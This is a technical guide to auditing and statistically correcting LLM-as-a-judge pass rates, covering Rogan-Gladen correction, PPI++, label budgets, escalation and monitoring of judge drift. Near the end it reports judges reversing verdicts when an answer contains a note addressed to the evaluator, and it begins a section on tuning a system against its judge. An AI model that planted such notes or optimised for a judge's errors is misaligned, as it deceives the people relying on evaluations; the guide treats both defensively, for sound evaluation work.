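Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026) summarises it for a trade news site in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google describes judges as "subjective models with their own distinct biases" and recommends three kinds of check.

The first is to score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large variation can mean that the rubric is ambiguous, as Google suggests, and rereading the rubric takes little time, but judges also vary for reasons unrelated to its wording. Small variation doesn't prove that the rubric is good either, as Tiwari's two judges show.

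Google also recommends comparing the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected measure so that a lenient judge doesn't look accurate just because most test items are valid.

The third check uses more than one judge. A team can give each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate judge, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. The shop already does this by grading relevance separately from faithfulness. Google also advises running at least two different models on the same outputs and watching for differences, which could reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review.

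A growing difference between two models is a useful warning, but the lack of one is little evidence that nothing is wrong. The nine judges in Kohli's study provided only about as much information as two independent ones. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges with highly correlated outputs, so that a panel doesn't count the same opinion several times.

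## Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

The shop can also use the labels that show how often its judge errs to correct the judge's pass rates. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 replies. The true share of acceptable replies is probably not 60%, because the judge passes some bad replies and fails some good ones, and these errors rarely cancel out. With estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the shop can estimate the true share and the uncertainty of that estimate.

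### Working back from the raw pass rate

Call the true share of acceptable replies θ and the judge's raw pass rate p. For the example judge, p was 0.3 + 0.6θ, where 0.3 is 1 minus the specificity and 0.6 is Youden's J. For any judge,

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the example judge, a raw rate of 60% becomes (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%.

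| Raw pass rate | Rogan-Gladen estimate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 66% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 87% | 95% |
| 92% | 103% |

This judge flatters a bad assistant and undersells a good one, with the switch at 75%.

The corrected rate in the last row, 103%, is impossible. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 can't pass more than 90% of replies in the long run, so a raw rate of 92% is due either to chance or to using error rates that don't fit these replies. Lee and colleagues, who recommend the correction, cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%. A team that gets 103% should also recheck its judge.

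The same idea works for rubrics with more than two levels, using a table that shows how often the judge gives each level to replies that deserve a given level. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers and a judge that avoided extreme grades. On average, it gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate down to 265. The correction needs enough labels at every level, so a team may have to merge rare levels first.

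### What the correction costs in precision

The shop doesn't know its judge's error rates exactly, because it estimated them from 200 labels. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate includes that uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable replies in the calibration set. The first term accounts for chance variation in which replies the judge saw, and the other two account for errors in the estimates of specificity and sensitivity. Dividing by J² magnifies all three.

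With a raw rate of 60%, 1,000 judged replies and 100 labels of each kind, the variance is (0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225) / 0.36, or 0.00275. The 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of that, which is about ±10 points. (Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate count, so that the interval works better in small samples. Here their adjustments widen it only slightly.)

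That is worse than ignoring the judge. If the 200 labelled replies are a random sample, the shop can report the share that people accepted, with an interval of about ±7 points. Judging more replies wouldn't make the corrected rate as precise, because three-quarters of its variance comes from the calibration labels. Even with unlimited judged replies, its interval would be about ±9 points.

The comparison gets worse for a good assistant. If 95% of replies are acceptable, 200 random labels give an interval of ±3 points by themselves, while the corrected rate, with the labels split evenly between good and bad replies, has one of ±10. Choosing the labels more carefully helps somewhat. When nearly all replies are acceptable, the estimate depends mostly on the judge's sensitivity, which only acceptable replies can reveal. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first,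 then dividing the rest so that

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For a raw rate of 87%, this gives 41 unacceptable and 159 acceptable replies, and an interval of ±8.

They also calculated how accurate a judge must be before the corrected rate beats human labels alone. This table assumes that the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and has graded an unlimited number of replies.

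| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the corrected estimate is more precise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | none |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |

None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was accurate enough at any true rate, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

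The correction removes the bias, and its intervals accurately reflect the remaining uncertainty. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates, with the same error rates as the example judge, 1,000 judged items and 200 labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates close to the 75% crossing point.

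### Starting from the human labels

Rogan-Gladen is imprecise partly because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of a random sample that people accept, which is a direct estimate of the true rate.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that share. The judge grades the labelled sample and a much larger one, and the difference between its two pass rates suggests whether the labelled sample happened to contain unusually good or bad replies:

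θ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people accept 52% of the 200 labelled replies. The judge passes 62% of those 200 and 60% of the other 1,000, so the labelled sample was probably a little better than usual. With a weight λ of 0.52, the estimate is 52% + 0.52 × (60% − 62%), or about 51%. The judge passes too many replies in both samples, and the subtraction removes that bias.

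The original method sets λ to 1. Its refinement, PPI++, chooses the weight that makes the variance smallest. For pass-or-fail verdicts, with m labels and n other judged replies, that is

λ = J × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)] ÷ (1 + m/n)

For the example judge, with θ at 50%, this is 0.625 / 1.2, or 0.52. If the judge's verdicts carry no information, J and λ are both 0, so PPI++ returns the human rate, while the Rogan-Gladen correction is undefined because it divides by J.

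These are the results for the shop's example, with the number of labels each method would need for a ±5-point interval if the judge could grade unlimited replies.

| Method | Interval with 200 labels and 1,000 judged replies | Labels needed for ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.3 | 640 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | 384 |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 | 240 |

PPI with a weight of 1 gives ±6.8, so nearly all the improvement here comes from choosing the weight well. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It also shows that for pass-or-fail labels, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

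Adding assumptions about the judge's error rates can sometimes make the corrected rate more accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the assistant's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a plausible range taken from the labels. This introduces some bias but reduces random error. The method's average squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to 30% lower than the best alternative's when it also grouped replies by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels.

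### When the share of good answers changes

PPI++ requires a labeled random sample of the replies being measured. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use labels from a different set of replies, as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, so it is more useful when the labels are old.

Suppose the shop's 200 labels come from last month's assistant. People accepted 50% of its replies, and the judge passed 60%. The new version's true acceptance rate is 60%, and the judge passes 66% of its replies.

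| Method | Estimate for the new version |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 60% |
| PPI, weight 1 | 56% |
| PPI++, weight 0.52 | 53% |

PPI++ stays close to the old human rate because it treats the difference between the samples as mostly chance. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated an assistant with a true rate of 50% and calibration sets with rates from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased in that simulation.

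A calibration set that deliberately includes many bad replies causes the same problem. If half the labelled replies are bad but 95% of the assistant's real replies are acceptable, PPI++ with the same weight gives about 64%, while Rogan-Gladen gives 95%. Such a set is good for measuring a judge's error rates but unsuitable for PPI++. A shop that wants to do both should label a random sample and keep the extra bad replies separate.

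The assumption behind the Rogan-Gladen correction can also fail. A judge that is more lenient with long replies will have a different specificity if the new assistant writes more of them. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long replies, correcting each group and then combining the results, although this leaves fewer labels for estimating each rate.

### How much labelling a judge can save

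In the shop's example, PPI++ makes 200 labels as useful as about 290. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for this effective number of labels:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of replies (1,200 in the example), and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)], so ρ depends on the assistant as well as the judge.

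| Share of replies that are acceptable | ρ² | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | 291 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 229 |

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each human label is worth about one and a half labels without the judge, and advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The example judge nearly meets the 0.4 target for a mediocre assistant but is not worth using to estimate the pass rate of a very good one, even though its error rates are the same for both. Even for the mediocre assistant, a person could have produced the 91 extra labels in about an hour and a half.

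A stronger judge would save more human labels. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels by more than half, however many replies the judge grades.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 95 of 100 replies are acceptable and the judge is right about 95 of the 100. The judge makes five errors, as many as there are bad replies. At best, it fails all five bad replies and five good ones, so half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong. Its ρ² is 0.47, which makes each label worth at most 1.9 labels without the judge. To beat the limit, a judge has to be right more often than the assistant's replies are acceptable, which gets harder as the assistant improves.

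In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a judge reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. This is a problem for anyone evaluating a newly released model, since it may be better than every available judge. The shop's judge compares replies with a policy, which is easier than solving each problem, so it could be more accurate than the shop's assistant. But the shop can't assume this without labels.

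The limit applies to methods that remove the bias. Using the raw scores requires no labels, but they can rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time could overstate or understate a model's pass rate by 15 points. Without further assumptions, two models' true pass rates would have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee that the raw scores rank them correctly.

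They also describe a case in which the judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order. Suppose a judge grades true-or-false answers by comparing them with its own. Several models get right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer disagrees with the judge and counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score. When Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, graded ten leading models this way, it changed their order considerably but didn't reverse it.

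### Testing whether failures are below a limit

Sometimes a team needs only good evidence that the failure rate is below some limit, not the rate itself. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's rate of "fail" verdicts, then lowers this second limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

Suppose the shop will launch only if fewer than 10% of replies are unfaithful, and it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly approving an assistant at that limit. If exactly 10% were unfaithful, the example judge would fail 0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 16% of replies. The shop therefore needs a measured failure rate clearly below 16%, by a margin that depends on what it knows about the judge.

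| Evidence | Highest share of "fail" verdicts allowed | True failure rate this corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judged replies, error rates known exactly | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 judged replies, error rates from 100 good and 100 bad replies | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| 200 random replies, graded by people | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Feng and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the oracle gap. An assistant with a true failure rate of 5% would usually pass the first test and fail the second, only because 200 labels are too few to estimate precisely how often the judge rejects good replies. They found a significant gap for every practical method they tried. Their own test was less likely than PPI to approve a good model, but they prefer it because it shows which of the judge's error rates is responsible for the gap.

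### Borrowing another version's labels

Comparing two versions makes it tempting to save on labels. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 replies from the old assistant and 66% of 1,000 from the new one. If the shop uses all 200 labels to measure the judge's error rates on the old assistant, then applies them to both, the estimated improvement is

difference = (66% − 60%) / J = 6 / 0.6 = 10 points

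with an interval of about ±7. If it instead labels 100 random replies from each version and uses PPI++, the interval is about ±11. Borrowing the labels makes the improvement statistically significant and labelling both versions doesn't.

The narrower interval is correct only if the judge treats both versions alike. When it doesn't, the borrowed error rates shift the new version's estimate by

[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

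where θ is the new version's true rate and J comes from the old one. In the earlier example of a false alarm, a new style of reply lowered the judge's sensitivity slightly, and the raw rate fell from 87% to 84% although faithfulness stayed at 95%. With borrowed error rates, the "corrected" rate falls from 95% to 90%, so the correction makes the false alarm bigger.

James Fiedler tested this with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, so Fiedler could check every estimate.

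He used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. To imitate a company with labels for its current model and none for a challenger, he measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. For comparison, he also tried methods that used labels from each model. These were the judges' values of J:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
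|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 than at grading Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The next table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The true lead was 4.8 points.

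| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels from both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

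The estimates corrected with borrowed error rates put the worse model ahead with high confidence. The raw pass rates had also put it ahead, and the correction made its apparent lead two or three times as large. The correction could not have reversed the order, because it only divides the raw difference by J, which is positive for any usable judge.

PPI++ used the same total number of labels and correctly found Gemma 3 ahead, but it overstated the lead. Fiedler's published error rates imply that Gemma 3 led by about 13 points on the calibration questions, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ gives little weight to a poor judge, so its estimate probably reflected the larger lead that Gemma 3 happened to have on the calibration questions. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided a confident mistake, but their intervals were too wide to be useful.

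In biology, the differences in J were far too large to be chance, which was a clear warning against borrowing labels. In mathematics they weren't statistically significant, and the two models were almost tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. Borrowed error rates still put it 8.9 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 behind with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 and 0.8 points behind, with intervals that included the true difference. A small difference in J is therefore not enough to justify borrowing labels when two versions are close.

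The difference between two models' raw scores can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. The judge overrated both models by 39 points, so the raw difference was almost exactly right and hid the judge's error.

### What to report with a judge's score

A measured rate can still need correction when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters gave the topics nearly the same average scores. The averaged scores of six judge models were 0.15 points too high for one topic and 0.06 points too low for another, on a five-point scale. Yet on 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the judges and the raters had a weighted kappa (a version of kappa for graded scores) of 0.66, which researchers commonly describe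 as "substantial agreement".

A standard test on the judges' raw scores found a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002). After a PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, which is the rate expected when there is no real difference.

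In his simulations with graded scores, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge with little random error makes even a small bias look significant. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but false findings could still occur 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81.

Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, released in September 2026, applies PPI corrections to small evaluations. He gives these rules for using it:

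- Tune the judge's prompt on different replies from the ones used for the correction.
- Choose the replies to label at random. To compare versions on the same questions, label every version's reply to each chosen question.
- Label at least 30 replies per version. The package gives no results with fewer than 15, and its correction needs at least 50 judged items.
- Correct the scores however good the agreement looks.

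With 30 labels, 300 replies in total and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge raises the effective number of labels only from 30 to 47. If the judge agrees with all 30 labels, PPI will treat it as perfect. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented labelled items per version, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing them.

He also warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, for fewer than 100 items. Most versions of the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. For a simple pass rate, he recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula that remains accurate in small samples.

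Combining Arawjo's checklist with Fiedler's, the shop's report could look like this:

| What to report | The shop's figures |
|---|---|
| Judge | exact model version, prompt and settings |
| Raw pass rate | 60% of 1,000 replies |
| Human labels | 200 replies chosen at random, labelled by the returns manager |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 (95% interval 0.83–0.94) |
| Specificity | 0.70 (0.60–0.78) |
| Youden's J | 0.60 (0.49–0.71) |
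| ρ² and effective labels | 0.38, worth 291 labels |
| Corrected pass rate | 50% (44%–56%), using PPI++ |

To compare two versions, the shop should report these figures for each, plus the difference between their J values with an interval for that difference. It should also state whether the versions shared any labels. If J is low, or clearly differs between versions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever method gives the most favourable result.

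## Running judges on live traffic: rare failures, false alarms and upkeep

The shop can use a corrected pass rate to estimate how many replies are bad, but not to identify them. Once the assistant is answering real customers, staff also want the judge to pick out the bad replies so they can contact the affected customers and fix the cause. This is much harder when bad replies are rare, because wrongly flagging even a small share of good replies can produce far more false alarms than there are bad replies.

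### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is bad, so 100,000 replies include 100 bad ones. The table shows what four judges would flag.

| Judge | Bad replies flagged | Good replies flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of bad replies, wrongly fails 5% of good ones | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly fails 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Example judge: catches 70%, wrongly fails 10% | 70 | 9,990 | 0.7% |
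| Catches 60%, wrongly fails 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 38% |

The last column is the judge's precision. If b is the share of replies that are bad,

precision = b × specificity / [b × specificity + (1 − b) × (1 − sensitivity)]

The last two judges both have a Youden's J of about 0.6, yet one has over 50 times the precision of the other. For finding rare failures, a judge that misses 40% of them but hardly ever raises a false alarm can be far more useful than one that catches more.

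A calibration set of 200 replies can't show whether a judge is this good. If the judge wrongly fails none of 100 acceptable replies, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 acceptable replies with no false alarms. Having staff read 100 flagged replies and count the bad ones is easier and measures precision directly, but it won't reveal the bad replies that the judge passed.

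### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, found that its judges raised more false flags than its analysts could handle. The judges look for problems such as false facts, excessive praise or a mishandled sign that a student is in danger. They work after the fact, while a separate system alerts teachers in real time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.5 million evaluations over six months flagged 140,000 failures, and that a second model did not confirm 94% of them.

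The team reworked 21 judges, which the company calls evaluators. Each one looks for a single type of failure and returns pass or fail with a reason. The team made three changes:

- **Repeated runs:** An evaluator runs the same model and rubric up to five times and raises a flag only if every run fails the output. It stops at the first pass, so most outputs need about one call. Outputs with split verdicts go on a lower-priority list.
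- **A judge model for each evaluator:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs 12 evaluators, mostly for tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 runs eight, including those for mathematical errors and cut-off replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 runs one.
- **Softer rubrics:** Depending on the evaluator, the new rubric passes anything debatable, requires the fault to dominate the reply, or has the judge assess the whole reply instead of failing it over one item on a checklist.

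For example, the old rubric for sycophancy could fail a reply for three phrases of praise close together, so it flagged warm replies that also corrected the student's work. The new one requires at least five such phrases and fails the reply only if praise has clearly displaced the teaching.

The team tested the changes on two sets of invented cases. One has 2,482 difficult requests with Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. The other has 570 human-reviewed egregious failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator.

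| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Egregious failures caught, by evaluator | 73–100% | 100% for all 21 |

False flags fell sharply, but the 49% precision may not hold on live traffic, where failures could be rarer. The team also chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, so precision would probably be lower on new ones. Of the 43 real flags, 30 were for malformed or cut-off replies, some of which ordinary code could find. Without the two evaluators for those problems, 13 of the remaining 58 flags were real, or 22%.

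Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test each change separately, but judging by their logs, the rubrics seem to have mattered most. The readability evaluator runs only once, so repeated runs can't explain why its flags fell from 11.3% of cases to none. When the team changed only the number of runs, requiring three failures instead of one, flags from three evaluators fell by about 40% on average. If false alarms had been independent from run to run, nearly all of them would have disappeared, so the judges were mostly repeating the same mistakes.

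The changes weren't enough for five other evaluators, which check whether a reply followed all of its instructions. These still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases. The team now favours writing a separate evaluator for each of the most important instructions.

### What planted failures can't show

The evaluators caught all 570 egregious failures, so the softer rubrics hadn't stopped them from working. This result doesn't measure the share of real failures they catch, because the team dropped every case that people considered borderline or on which people and model judges disagreed, leaving only failures that judges had already recognised. Even for obvious failures, catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

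The changes are most likely to hide subtle failures, because several of the new rubrics instruct the judge to pass anything debatable. Requiring a fail verdict on every run adds to the risk. If runs are independent, an obvious failure that the judge detects 99% of the time will get five fails in a row 95% of the time, but a subtle one that it detects 60% of the time will get them only 8% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because their analysts' time is scarce, but say the rule would be wrong for a system that has to moderate replies in real time.

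One of their cases shows how easily a serious failure can look minor. During a conversation about schoolwork, a student showed signs of distress, including mentioning a note they had written the night before, and the reply ignored these signs. Some versions of the student-safety evaluator passed this reply. The team rejected those versions only because a person had read the case and marked it as a failure.

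The shop could plant some replies that say "60 days" and others that say "about a month", then report how often the judge catches each kind. Reading replies with split verdicts is a better way to find the judge's misses than reading passed replies at random, which would find very little. If the judge misses 5 bad replies in 100,000, someone who reads 1,000 of those it passed has about a 5% chance of finding one.

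### Sampling and escalation

To estimate an overall pass rate, the shop can judge a random 1% of its traffic. But with 100 bad replies in 100,000, that sample would contain one bad reply on average, and none 37% of the time. To find rare failures, the shop has to check every reply, so each check has to be cheap.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, scores every output with a cheap judge and a sample of outputs with a judge that costs eight times as much. In tests with artificial drops in quality, this method caught a drop confined to one topic at 21% to 43% of the cost of running the expensive judge on every output. It worked only when Li tracked each topic separately, because a mild drop in one topic disappeared in the overall average. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) distils a judge into ordinary programs, which cut labelling costs by a factor of 45 to 50 and can leave hard cases to a language model.

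Passing hard cases on is called escalation. The system accepts the cheap judge's verdict if its confidence is high and otherwise sends the case to a stronger judge or a person. But a judge that reports 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time, so Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human labels to decide how much confidence is enough:

1. Run the judge on the labelled items and record its confidence in each verdict.
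2. Start with a very strict threshold. Among the verdicts above it, count disagreements with people and calculate an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate.
3. Lower the threshold in steps, stopping before that limit exceeds the rate of disagreement the team will accept.

Suppose the shop will accept a disagreement rate of 5%, and the judge disagrees with the returns manager on 3 of the 100 verdicts above some threshold. The observed rate is 3%, but the upper limit on the true rate at 90% confidence is 6.6%, so the shop needs a stricter threshold or more labels.

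Jung and colleagues tested a chain of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. The chain met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 trials and needed GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its verdicts, but it gave no verdict on 37% of the comparisons. People tended to disagree more on the comparisons it skipped, so a team that sends such cases to a person may need more than one opinion. The models are now obsolete, but the procedure works with any judge whose confidence helps predict whether its verdicts are right.

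A guarantee about overall agreement isn't enough when failures are rare, since a judge that passes everything would agree with the manager on 99.9% of the shop's replies. The shop should therefore escalate every "fail" verdict as well as doubtful passes. With the first judge in the table of flags, the shop would send about 5,100 replies in 100,000 to a second judge for "fail" verdicts alone. If the second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real flags and 250 false ones would remain, a precision of 27%. If it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, precision would be 3.5%.

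### Decision models as the first judge

Decision models are an obvious choice for the cheap judge, since their probabilities can be used to decide which cases to escalate. They are also fast. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and Decider with three inexpensive language models, the language models took 5 to 350 times as long.

The language models made many of the same mistakes, though. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the language models' verdicts on the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because human raters had often disagreed on the same items.

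A system that escalates only doubtful cases would keep those confident errors, and these language models would rarely have corrected them anyway. When the researchers replayed the recorded verdicts as two-stage systems, no system that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. But on seven of the nine sets of material, such a system matched the best language model for less than half the price.

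Li and colleagues tested Jev in September 2026 and gained more accuracy from escalation because their second judge, GPT-6 Astra, was much better at hard questions. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors.

| Material | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
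| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets, tested live, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Jev is less confident on harder material, so more cases go to GPT-6 and the saving shrinks. A threshold chosen on one kind of material can also fail on another. With about 100 local labels, choosing the threshold by observed accuracy alone carried a 45% risk of falling more than two points below GPT-6. Using the lower confidence limit on accuracy instead cut that risk to about 5%.

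A judge's confidence can also be useless. On general free-text answers with no reference or source, Jev agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, though its average confidence was 91%. GPT-5.4 did little better. The shop's judge has the policy in its prompt, which should help, but the shop still needs to check that confident verdicts are usually right.

Accuracy also depends on the decision model. Subramanian (2026) tested 14 of them in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, and their accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 67% to 85%. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a reference answer for each question, 11 of the 14 reached 90% to 93%, about as accurate as judges that reason at length.

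The judges also differed in how easily text inside an answer could mislead them. When the wrong answer included a note addressed to the evaluator, DReX-Max reversed none of its correct verdicts, Jev reversed 23% and Mercury-Decide reversed 49%. A customer could get the shop's assistant to include such a note in a reply, so the shop should test for this before choosing a judge.

### When to recheck a judge

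A judge's error rates can change after a team has measured them. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate to learn that the products hadn't got worse. Other changes are easier to miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a case in which Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1. The software kept returning scores as usual, but the new version gave 93% of the proposals under review the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% dropped out of it.

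A judge's agreement with people can also fall when the judge hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (2026) attributes this to changes in users, policies or the cases that come up, and treats revising the prompt as regular maintenance. If the shop starts selling sandals, customers will ask questions that the judge's calibration set doesn't cover. Labels also go out of date. If the returns period changes from 30 days to 45, replies labelled correct last month are now wrong, and any examples in the judge's prompt follow the old rule.

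When the pass rate falls, the shop needs to know whether the assistant or the judge changed. Li keeps a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, called anchors, and has the current judge regularly rescore some of them. Changes to the assistant can't affect these old outputs, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In tests, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs after a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 110 of 120 after a switch to stricter instructions.

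Frequent checks can cause false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated on 20 independent days, has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Li found that a common approach, retesting a rolling window after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method adds up evidence over time and sets a threshold that limits false alarms regardless of how often the results are checked.

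Old anchors can't show how the judge handles questions about sandals, so the shop also needs fresh labels. Netflix uses judges to check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe adding about 300 human ratings a week during tests to an initial set of about 900. If the judge's agreement with people falls too far, a program revises the rubric and a person reviews the result. At a minute each, 300 ratings would take the shop five hours a week, so it might label 50 instead and recheck more thoroughly when something changes:

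| What happens | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings change | Rescore labelled replies with both versions before switching |
| The assistant's model, prompt or style changes | Label a sample of the new replies |
| The policy, products or customers change | Correct old labels and add new kinds of question |
| The pass rate jumps for no known reason | Rescore the anchors, then read some replies |
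| Staff reject more flags or disagree more with the judge | Read the disagreements and revise the rubric |

### Tuning a system against its judge

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a team, or a program, keeps changing the assistant to raise its score. The score reflects both the quality of the replies and the judge's errors, so choosing the highest-scoring version favours versions that the judge overrates. Trying more versions makes it more likely that one will score well because of a mistake.

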